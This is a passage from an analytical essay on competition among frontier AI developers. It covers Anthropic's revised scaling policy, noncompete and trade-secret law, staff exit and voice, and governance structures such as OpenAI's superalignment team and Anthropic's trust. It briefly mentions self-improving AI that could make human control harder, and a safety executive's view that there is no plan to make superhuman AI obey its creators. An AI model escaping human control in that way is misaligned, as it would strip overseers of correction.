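Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development would be bad overall because of the risks of concentrated power, but stresses that the answer is very unclear. The conclusion depends partly on Hadshar and Davidson's view that there is less than a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI whose goals differ from its makers'. Critics reply that human abuse of power matters only if humans stay in control. Anyone who thinks humans will probably lose control has more reason to want a single project, provided that it would be more cautious.

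Critics also worry about theft. If several projects have a dangerous model, thieves need to break into only the least secure one, and more people know enough to leak something useful. A split adds another set of computers to protect and another group of people who know the secrets. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could require strong security everywhere, but admit they may be wrong.

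A split's effect on power depends on how many developers already exist. A second frontier developer limits the first far more than a sixth does. In June 2026, OpenAI would have been four or five months ahead of everyone else if Anthropic's models had not existed. People who agree on that figure can still disagree about whether the split was good. Someone worried about racing would say that Anthropic deprived OpenAI of months it could have spent on testing, while someone worried about power would say that Anthropic kept OpenAI from being alone at the top for those months.

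Forethought also thinks that the quality of regulation and oversight matters more than whether there is one project or several. If that is right, the same breakaway could do good in an industry with mandatory testing and harm in one without it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of AI capability and the precautions each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level.

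The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change with the racing argument. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

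Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. This closely matches Armstrong's result that a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Since the leading companies were so close in late 2026, the promise probably did not apply then.

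Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also describes problems that even a company without rivals would have faced. It often could not tell whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high either. It also expected that no company could achieve some of the later precautions alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

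According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. But a company with no policy has the same freedom, and the earlier promise mattered because it appeared to limit Anthropic's freedom to decide whether to pause.

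The episode is good evidence that competition can weaken a careful company's promises. It is not evidence for the racing argument's other claim, that Anthropic's founding made OpenAI less careful. Testing that claim would require knowing what OpenAI would have done if only Google and the other developers had been behind it.

Anthropic's share prospectus is further evidence of the pressure on the company. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or having its AI systems improve themselves, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies tend to list every risk in a prospectus, so this one may be overstated. A few months earlier, Anthropic had also warned that self-improving AI could make it much harder for people to stay in control, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company is therefore pursuing something it considers very dangerous, partly because others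 would do so anyway.

### The standards that rivals copied

Anthropic also hoped that other developers would copy its policy. In its review, Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also began using filters like Anthropic's to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later required frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI agrees that company frameworks served as a foundation for these rules.

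If Anthropic's example led OpenAI to adopt a safety framework, that is a substantial achievement, but Anthropic is assessing its own influence. METR helped develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and promoted it to AI companies, so OpenAI might have adopted one anyway. Still, a proposal is probably more persuasive when a direct competitor has already shown that it can operate under it.

Anthropic has also asked governments for binding rules, backing transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. According to The Decoder, Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, with a government agency able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. A rule that binds every developer would remove much of the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

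The clearest case of one company matching another came in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. ANI reported that Altman agreed with Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would also host outside evaluators. In early October, just after the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, so it is too early to say how much access they will get.

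If independent evaluators do get good access, their work could matter more than the pledges. Forethought's hope that companies will compete on safety depends on outsiders being able to tell which company is safer. Evaluators inside two rival companies could judge this much better than customers can.

Most of the precautions that have spread, though, such as filters, published frameworks and outside evaluators, don't require a developer to give up much of its lead. Anthropic says it introduced its filters and related safeguards at reasonable cost. In its 2026 policy, it promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when it could do so at similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay a model to catch up. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does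 too. A careful rival therefore seems able to raise the standard for such precautions, but much less able to get anyone to slow down.

Developers' willingness to copy one another can also lower standards. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should commit to pausing if Anthropic can't. Other developers can now cite Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, when they decline to promise a pause.

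### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic refused terms that the Pentagon wanted, and OpenAI took a contract. Someone who worries about racing can point out that the Pentagon still got a frontier developer to work with, and that the business went to the less restrictive supplier. If such refusals regularly cost a careful company money and change nothing else, the company will find them harder to justify to its shareholders.

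Without Anthropic, however, the Pentagon could have gone straight to OpenAI, and perhaps nobody at the frontier would have objected. Anthropic's refusal showed the public that a leading developer considered the terms unacceptable, and it let staff elsewhere compare their own company with Anthropic. Pressure from Anthropic's own researchers may have contributed to the refusal.

Someone worried about concentrated power could argue either way. A government that can choose between several suppliers depends less on any one company, which limits what a private developer can demand. But the same choice makes it harder for any company to limit what the government does. A sole supplier would have far more influence if it refused a request, although a government with no other option might force it to comply.

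### The case against founding Anthropic

Critics can accept that Anthropic's founders were sincere and still think the company has done net harm. In their view, the founders believed that a race to build powerful AI might kill everyone, and responded by adding another competitor. They argue that the company attracted researchers and donors who might otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere or campaigned against the race. They also argue that it made the race look more respectable, because a worried researcher could now join a developer seen as responsible instead of refusing to take part.

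These critics also think competition predictably changed Anthropic. Some early supporters had understood that the company would stay slightly behind the frontier, close enough to study dangerous systems without pushing other developers forward. Some employees have since said this was a strategy at the time, not a promise. Either way, Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in 2024, and two years later Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. The critics see little reason to expect the next company founded specifically to be careful to do better.

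Anthropic argues that its participation makes AI development safer because others will build powerful AI whether or not it takes part. Some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. If Anthropic alone stopped, only developers it considers less careful would remain at the frontier. In its view, staying there lets it do this research, show competitors that a company can take precautions and still compete, and argue for regulation more credibly because the rules would restrict Anthropic too.

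Anthropic can also point to real restraint. It says it had trained the first Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. But this example supports the critics too, because Anthropic's delay did not stop OpenAI from starting the public race.

The evidence supports the claim that others will build advanced AI anyway in one respect. Until 2026, Anthropic's models mostly made little difference to the size of OpenAI's lead, because Google or xAI was about as close to OpenAI. So for most of its history, Anthropic probably added little pressure through its models' scores alone. It may have added more through its hostility to OpenAI, its demand for chips and staff, and the example it set for investors, none of which the scores measure.

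But every developer in a race can say that the others will continue without it, and if they all act on that belief, they make it true. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the equivalent problem between states as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced and races only because it expects the others to. The solution is therefore a way to verify that everyone has stopped. Anthropic's position in June 2026 fits this description. According to Fortune, it supported a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

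Someone can accept the critics' case against founding Anthropic in 2021 without wanting it to close now. If it closed, many of its staff would probably join its competitors, and OpenAI might gain months of lead without becoming more careful. But Anthropic has already shown that a developer can take basic precautions and stay at the frontier, so dissenters who left a developer to found another careful company now would add less by showing it again. Their company would also be one more that has to agree to any pause and whose compliance the others would have to check.

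## Holding a lead by making departure harder

A leading developer that refuses its dissenters' demands can still keep its lead if they cannot compete with it after they leave. Companies and governments can prevent them from competing in several ways, each of which restricts something different.

| Instrument | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Noncompete | Bars a former employee from joining or founding a competitor for a set period | Leaving the industry, criticising the company |
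| Trade-secret suit | Lets a company sue over confidential information that a former employee took | Competing with general skills and new ideas |
| Unvested equity or retention pay | Promises shares or cash that an employee receives only by staying, often in instalments | Leaving for something worth more |
| Non-disparagement term | Bars a former employee from criticising the company | Competing with it |
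| State secrecy | Makes it a crime to reveal the work | Resigning |

In the exit-voice game, unvested equity and retention pay both lower E, the value of leaving. If a researcher with E = 0.5 would forfeit shares worth 0.6 by leaving, her E falls to −0.1 and she can no longer credibly threaten to leave. A noncompete lowers E only for someone who wants to join or found a competitor. It also reduces R, the leader's extra loss when a dissenter founds a rival, so the leader has less reason to listen to dissenters.

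### Michigan's accidental experiment

Michigan banned noncompetes from 1905 until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban while reforming antitrust law, apparently without noticing. Local lawyers soon spotted the change. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used the repeal to measure what noncompetes do. They followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the repeal, either in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes. They counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer, and compared Michigan with the other states to remove any national trend.

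In this early draft of the study, the repeal made Michigan inventors outside the car industry 19.8% less likely to change jobs, relative to inventors in the other states. The effect was stronger for inventors who built mainly on their employer's patents and for those in a narrow technical field. A programmer can take her skills to a company in another industry, but most employers that want a speech recognition scientist compete with her current employer. People who train frontier models are in much the same position as the scientist.

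Even so, about four in five of the expected moves happened. Job changes in Michigan rose, though more slowly than elsewhere, then jumped in the late 1990s. A local employment lawyer attributed the jump to judges growing tired of noncompetes. He said employers had also become less keen on them, because the contracts that kept their own staff from joining rivals also stopped them from hiring their rivals' staff.

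Some of the people held back by noncompetes went into other work. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) finds that technical professionals in Michigan became more likely to switch industry after the state repealed its ban on noncompetes, and that those who switched earned less. That outcome is good for a company trying to protect its lead, because no competitor gains the work it loses.

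Noncompetes can also restrict people who have no secrets to take. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2024) randomly varied the terms of about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Removing a noncompete raised moves between competing employers by 30% to 57%, and they found no sign that information leaked as a result. A senior AI researcher knows far more that a competitor would want than a freelance recruiter does, so the leakage finding probably doesn't apply to AI researchers.

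### Which spinoffs still form

The Michigan study counts job changes, most of which don't create a new company. *Enforcing Covenants Not to Compete* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2014) examines spinoffs directly, using records of about 5.5 million new firms in 30 US states from 1990 to 2008.

States with strict noncompete laws may differ from lenient ones in many other ways, so the study used law firms as a control group. Courts in every state refuse to enforce noncompetes against lawyers. The study measured how spinoffs differ from other new firms, both among law firms and in other industries, and checked whether the gap between those two differences changes as the law gets stricter.

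When noncompete enforcement was one standard deviation stricter, the entry rate of spinoffs in the parent's own industry was 0.13 percentage points lower. The spinoffs that did form started with 1.1% more employees relative to other new firms and were 0.12 percentage points more likely to survive their first year. Their founders had earned 1.7% more at the parent. The final version of the study, *Screening Spinouts* (2018), also finds fewer but larger and longer-lived spinoffs.

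For a new firm with ten employees, 1.1% is only about a tenth of a person, and the advantages in growth and survival faded within about three years. Strict enforcement may also raise the average performance of spinoffs without making any of them stronger, by discouraging the founders least likely to succeed. Starr gives this explanation in Maryland Smith's *How Noncompete Clauses Can Backfire* (2017).

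A filter like this does little for a frontier leader, whose main worry is strong challengers. Suppose five groups want to leave and found rivals, two with a 20% chance of reaching the frontier and three with a 3% chance. The chance that at least one reaches it is about 42%. If noncompetes stop all three weak groups, the leader faces 60% fewer spinoffs, but the chance that at least one reaches the frontier falls only to 36%.

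Two details make the study harder to apply to AI. Spinoffs in strict states tended to come from smaller parents, probably because large companies can afford to sue more often, and a frontier developer can afford excellent lawyers. But Starr and his colleagues counted only spinoffs in the same state as the parent, so a founder who moved to California to escape a noncompete would look the same in their data as one whom the law had stopped from founding a company.

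*Born Different* (Baslandze and Vardishvili, 2025) found a similar effect on spinoffs that inventors founded or joined early. Each extra point on an index of how strict the laws were was associated with roughly 4% lower odds that a company would produce such a spinoff. Technological leaders produced the most innovative spinoffs, so they have the most reason to want strict laws. In the year after an inventor left for a spinoff, the parent company's rate of innovation fell by about 8% compared with companies whose inventor had left for an established firm. It took about five years to recover.

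Evidence from loosening the law supports the same conclusion. When Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers, the number of technology establishments rose by 10.2%, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Noncompete Reform Research Note* (2023). But that figure covers all technology businesses, not only those that former employees founded to compete with their old employer.

Strict enforcement of noncompetes may also slow the companies it protects. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that when states made noncompetes easier to enforce, companies invested more in research but inventors produced fewer patents, partly because they changed jobs less often. A leader would benefit most if it could bind its own staff and still hire freely from everyone else, but a law that applies to the whole industry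 doesn't allow this.

### California's ban

A nineteenth-century California statute voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there, so the American researchers best able to found a frontier developer are mostly free to do so the day after they resign. Companies can't easily avoid the ban by writing another state's law into the contract, because California's courts rejected that approach in 1971.

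The ban on noncompetes leaves companies with tools that are harder to use. Marx and Fleming point out in *Non-compete Agreements* that an employer can easily find out that a former employee works for a competitor, but can rarely tell whether she is keeping its secrets. Under a noncompete, the employer needs to know only that she works for the competitor.

If California enforced noncompetes, well-funded founders might pay to be released from them. Marx and Fleming mention that Nortel, a telecoms company, paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive from his noncompete. Safe Superintelligence has raised more than 700 times that amount. But a leading developer could refuse any offer if it feared the founders would become serious rivals.

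A noncompete might not have preserved OpenAI's longest lead either. If one had delayed Anthropic's founders by a year, Claude 3 Opus would presumably have appeared a year later, but Google would still have passed GPT-4 in May 2024, only 75 days after Anthropic actually did.

### Google DeepMind's noncompetes in Britain

Britain allows noncompetes, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that noncompetes there last six to twelve months. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, they particularly affect staff on key projects such as Gemini, and some senior researchers get garden leave, in which the company pays them not to work elsewhere, for a full year, which one former employee called "forever in AI."

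A year's delay protects more of the lead when the founders' knowledge goes out of date faster. The spinoff in the earlier example started 24 months behind the leader and became its nearest competitor after about 18.5 months. If its founders have to wait a year but can keep up through published research, it still starts 24 months behind and becomes the nearest competitor after about 32 months. If they have only what they knew when they left, it starts 36 months behind and takes about 51 months.

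The available figures don't suggest that DeepMind has stopped its staff from leaving for rivals. Over the year to August 2026, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to data from the research firm Zeki published in Fortune (2026). Many of them may have worked in California, and others may have waited out their noncompetes, so the noncompetes could still have delayed some departures. HR Grapevine quotes a former employee as saying that colleagues in Britain had considered moving to California to avoid them.

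DeepMind also tried to keep its ideas from leaving by tightening its review of research papers and holding back some sensitive ones for six months. Its balance of hiring and losses worsened at about the same time. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have put off staff who care about publishing. If so, the rules led some people to leave and take their knowledge with them.

British law may soon restrict the noncompetes DeepMind can use. A government working paper proposes limiting their length, with three months as one example, according to the law firm Freshfields.

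### Suing over trade secrets

In California, a company whose staff leave for a competitor can still sue over trade secrets. Lawyers cited in *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) say AI companies increasingly do so because competition for engineers is fierce and AI technology has little other legal protection.

In the main test so far, xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced the theft or that the former employees used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*).

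xAI tried again and lost in June. This time Lin held that asking a new recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. She also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew a former xAI engineer might have disclosed secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She did not let xAI amend its complaint again.

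Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this one of the hardest questions in such cases. An expert can recognise a copy of distinctive machinery, but a stolen training method may leave no visible trace in the finished model.

Apple and OpenAI have each accused former employees of taking confidential information. Apple sued OpenAI and two of its own former employees, and in August 2026 said that at least 11 more had kept or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI then accused a former employee of taking more than 100 secret files to Apple, which said it had found no evidence of this, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*. OpenAI's accusation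 concerns unreleased hardware, where files and drawings may matter more than they do in model training.

A new company could be more vulnerable to a lawsuit than OpenAI was, because when the accused employees are also the founders, the court doesn't need separate evidence that their new employer induced the alleged misconduct. A suit could also frighten investors before any judge ruled. But founders who take no files and rely on memory would be hard to stop.

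### Shares, pay and silence

OpenAI once used departing employees' vested equity, the shares they had already earned, to discourage them from criticizing the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked people who left to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, even though he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth.

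Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, although he had signed company documents that allowed it. Within days OpenAI withdrew the terms and released most former staff from their promises.

The terms hid disagreement from the public and from colleagues who remained, so a polite or silent exit from OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that the person agreed with the company. The terms did not stop competition, since a former employee could sign, keep her shares and found a rival without saying why.

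Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in July 2024. He said some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal the terms. According to him, Anthropic had never made vested equity depend on them, was removing them, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. The financial threat was therefore much weaker than at OpenAI, but the terms could still have kept some criticism private.

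Unvested equity is more likely to keep people from leaving. Someone due $4 million in shares over four years loses $2 million by resigning halfway through. That loss is a strong reason not to move to a university or a charity, but a competitor can offer $2 million to replace it. The loss should also matter little to someone confident of founding a successful company. Each of Anthropic's founders had a stake worth about $17 billion before the company's share offering, and even a 1% chance of repeating that has an expected value of $170 million.

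Only the largest retention packages, which now run to hundreds of millions of dollars, can match what staff hope to earn by founding a rival. These packages may still fail to keep people whose objection isn't about money, and once paid out, they give staff the means to leave. But if a leader can keep its dissenters with pay alone, it can protect its lead without changing any decision they object to.

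### Leaving a secret state project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons. He went back to Britain, moved into medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons.

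He could resign but could not have founded a competitor, because the government controlled the uranium, the plutonium and the enormous plants that produced them, and no investor could have paid for a private bomb. Dissenters in a secret AI project could be in a similar position if the state classified the methods and controlled the largest data centres. The state might set up a second laboratory for them, but it would decide whether to allow a competitor.

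Some of the Manhattan Project's staff still helped an existing rival. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave secrets to the Soviet Union, and later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a committed communist, passed on more. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans, and historians generally think espionage sped up its work. So a leader that prevents dissenters from competing openly may cause a few of them to leak secrets instead, which can harm its lead just as much.

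It would probably be harder to keep people and their knowledge inside an AI project than it was with the Manhattan Project. The first recruits would come from private companies and already know how to train frontier models, and other countries have chips and money. The American government could more easily stop recruits from founding a rival in the United States than stop a foreign researcher from returning home to work for one.

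### Silence or protest

Hirschman and Schoppa both thought that people who can't leave may protest more, whereas the exit-voice game predicts that they will stay silent.

People on both sides of the debate over making departure harder can cite the Manhattan Project. In July 1945, 70 scientists at its Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard urging President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. The scientists were able to object despite the project's secrecy, but officials did not pass the petition on to Truman before the bombing. The project's main work was nearly finished, so the scientists could not have hurt it by leaving.

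Pay provides some indirect evidence that employers respond less to people who can't leave. Marx and Fleming cite research by Mark Garmaise, who found that executives stayed in their jobs longer and earned less where courts enforced noncompetes strictly. If a company can pay staff less because they can't leave, it can probably also ignore more of their objections, although nobody has tested this with disputes about safety.

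Staff restricted by noncompetes may organise, though the evidence from DeepMind is slight. In April 2025, when the company's noncompetes drew public complaints, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London employees were trying to join a union, largely over Google's military contracts. The report gave no indication that the noncompetes caused the union drive, and some staff had already quit over the contracts.

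Researchers in California, where leaving is easy, have been at least as outspoken. Those whom Curi interviewed in 2026 were pressing their companies from inside while competitors tried to hire them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, a safety executive who stayed, said publicly that there was a more than 10% risk of AI killing everyone in the next decade, according to The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making AI that surpasses humans obey its creators. So people seem willing to speak up even when they can easily leave, and being able to leave probably makes it safer to do so.

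A noncompete would not have affected Coxon, because he left the industry, but a non-disparagement term might have silenced him. A leading developer that used only noncompetes would lose its most alarmed staff and keep those who wanted to build a more careful rival. Those who stayed might then argue for more caution inside the company.

### When AI does more of the research

Staff may lose their leverage even if they remain free to leave. If AI systems can do a researcher's work, the value to the leader of her staying (L) falls, and so does her power to change its decisions.

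Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company rated the work with its own models, no outsider has checked the figure, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The rise is striking if the method stayed the same, but it is weak evidence of how many people Anthropic could do without.

For a while, automation could increase some people's leverage. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI now does 26 days' worth of the work almost instantly, leaving 74. A resignation that causes a ten-day delay now lengthens the project by about 14% instead of 10%. A researcher loses her leverage only when AI can do her part of the work. The last people to lose it may be those who choose what to investigate or judge whether the AI's results are sound. The leading developer could afford to pay enormous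 sums to keep a few dozen such people, but not thousands.

Automation could also let a small team build a strong rival, as Discovery Loop's founders hope to. That would raise both E and R, so a leader would worry less about losing a dissenter's work and more about competing with her. If L falls from 0.7 to 0.2, R must exceed 0.8 instead of 0.3 for the leader to give way, after R is discounted for the chance that she never founds a rival.

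Whether R rises depends on whether the founders can use AI as good as the leader's. If automation makes only the leader 75% faster, the spinoff in the earlier example stops catching up. If the same AI also makes the spinoff 75% faster, it gains about 1.3 months on the leader each month instead of 0.75, and closes its 24-month gap in 18 months instead of 32. The founders would still need chips, which automated researchers can't replace.

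A leader that keeps its best models for its own use would therefore weaken its staff's bargaining position, because it would need them less and they would find it harder to compete if they left. But it would also give up revenue from customers. Researchers who expect this have a reason to make their demands, or leave, while they are still hard to replace.

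## Holding a lead by giving dissenters power inside

A leader that can't stop its dissenters from competing can try to make them want to stay. Pay may not be enough to keep someone who thinks the company is about to do something disastrous, so it may have to give up some control. It can do this in four main ways.

| Form | What dissenters get | Price to the leader in coherence | Signs that it is binding |
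|---|---|---|---|
| Being heard | A right to object to senior people and get an answer | Slower decisions, and more people who know the plans | Objections have changed decisions, and the objectors still work there |
| Guaranteed resources | A fixed share of chips, staff or money | Less freedom to move resources to the main project | The team controls the resources and outsiders can count them |
| A share in decisions | Votes, board seats or a veto | Deadlock, and bargaining over unrelated matters | The leadership can't remove the people who hold this power or rewrite the rules |
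| A separate unit | Its own head, budget and programme | Duplicated work and rivalry between units | Someone other than the leadership pays for it |

The signs matter because a dissenter has to decide whether to believe the leader. In the exit-voice game, leaving is worth E to her and winning the dispute outright is worth 1. Suppose E is 0.5 and the leader promises her 0.8. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that it will keep its word, staying is worth 0.56 and she stays. If the leader has broken an earlier promise and she puts the chance at 50%, staying is worth only 0.4 and she leaves. Even a promise of everything she asked for would then be worth only 0.5 to her, no more than leaving, so a leader with that reputation has to give her something it can't easily take back.

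Leaders also have more reason to make such promises than to keep them. They promise when the dissenter is hard to replace and has somewhere else to go, but a year later they may have hired other people, or she may no longer have other offers. A right to be heard is the easiest to withdraw, because the leader can keep holding the meetings and ignore what people say. If people lose their jobs after objecting, as three safety researchers did at OpenAI in October 2026, the remaining staff may stop believing in the right, even if the company had other reasons for dismissing them.

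### OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It called this problem superalignment and promised the team, over the next four years, a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team never got the resources OpenAI had promised it. His colleague Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that the team lasted less than a year before both its leaders stepped down and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In reply, Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

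The promise was hard to enforce, though it sounded precise. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units throughout the four years, or 20 units' worth in total, either spread out at 5 a year or delivered mostly in the last year. On any of these readings, the amount stayed fixed while OpenAI's supply grew. If the supply had reached 400 units, even the most generous reading would have given the team a twentieth of it. Because the promise allowed all these readings, a team member who was short of chips after six months could not have proved that OpenAI had broken it.

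Companies know how to write firmer guarantees. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers specify which delivery milestones trigger payments and what happens if rent goes unpaid, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A supplier can sue if the company breaks its contract, but a safety team is part of the company it would have to sue. To get a similar guarantee, the team would probably need an outside body, such as a trust or a regulator, with the power to enforce it.

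Keeping the promise might also have slowed OpenAI more than losing the team's leaders did. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's speed rises with the square root of its computing power. Setting aside a fifth of that power for the team would slow the main project by about 11% and shorten the lead by about 2.5 months over two years. In the earlier worked example, losing staff slowed the leader by 5% and shortened the lead by 1.2 months. If the developer's computing power doubled and the team's share fell to a tenth of the total, the two losses would be about equal.

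This comparison makes safety research look like a pure loss, but OpenAI's safety work on human feedback improved its products too. The comparison also leaves out what the competitor gains. OpenAI lost research it had called vital, and Leike, who had been leading it, joined Anthropic, a rival with its own safety programme. He went there to work on scalable oversight (helping people check the work of AI systems more capable than they are) and on automating alignment research. Lazzaro thought the job sounded almost identical to Leike's old one.

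### What a dissenting employee at Anthropic could stop

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI without the authority Dario Amodei had asked for, and the company they founded sets out in writing how control is divided. The rules for its public shareholders took effect with its share offering, which closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, describes three kinds of share that carry votes but no claim on profits. The seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Another share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect most of the directors. Employees other than the founders get shares that carry a vote "only on certain limited matters".

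Suppose a researcher at Anthropic thinks the company is becoming reckless. What she could do depends on what she wants to change:

| Her aim | Who decides | Her best chance |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a model's release | Management, under the board | Persuade them, since shareholders don't vote on releases |
| Replace the chief executive | The board, with four of its seven members elected by the trust | Persuade the trustees to choose directors who agree with her |
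| Change one of the other three directors | The founders, through their 50.1% | Persuade four of the seven founders |
| Keep the founders from overruling the trust | The founders and employees, voting together | Vote against it with her employee shares |

The trust could be her most powerful ally, but it works slowly. It can elect and remove directors but can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* She would have to convince the trustees, they would have to convince or replace their directors, and those directors would have to outvote the rest of the board. A release she objects to might be two weeks away. The board also has a safety and risk committee, which would be quicker to approach. Its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful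 AI?*

She might get further with the founders. Any four of them control how their share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Employees who own ordinary shares would then share that decision with every outside investor who has a vote.

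The employee shares matter most if the founders and the trust come into conflict. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If the founders can't do it alone, staff who have more faith in the trustees could protect the trust by voting no. That gives staff real power, but only over whether the trustees keep theirs, so it would not help a researcher whose objection the trustees had already heard and dismissed.

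Employees also don't have an equal say. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allocating these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock that employees have pledged to charity, so an early employee who pledged a large amount could have many votes, while a safety researcher who joined last year would have hardly any. The employee shares expire when the founders' share does, which happens once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

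Whether the trustees would side with a worried researcher is hard to predict. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's lawyers for the project, described the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics. In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier complained that two AI safety experts had left the trust and might not have been replaced by similar people. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees choose their own successors, so neither staff nor investors can easily change its makeup.

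According to the same critique, the trust may not have been binding at all, because under the terms before the share offering, a large enough majority of shareholders could rewrite its rules. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that nonetheless described Anthropic's structure as a better model than OpenAI's, though with the underlying tension unresolved in both.

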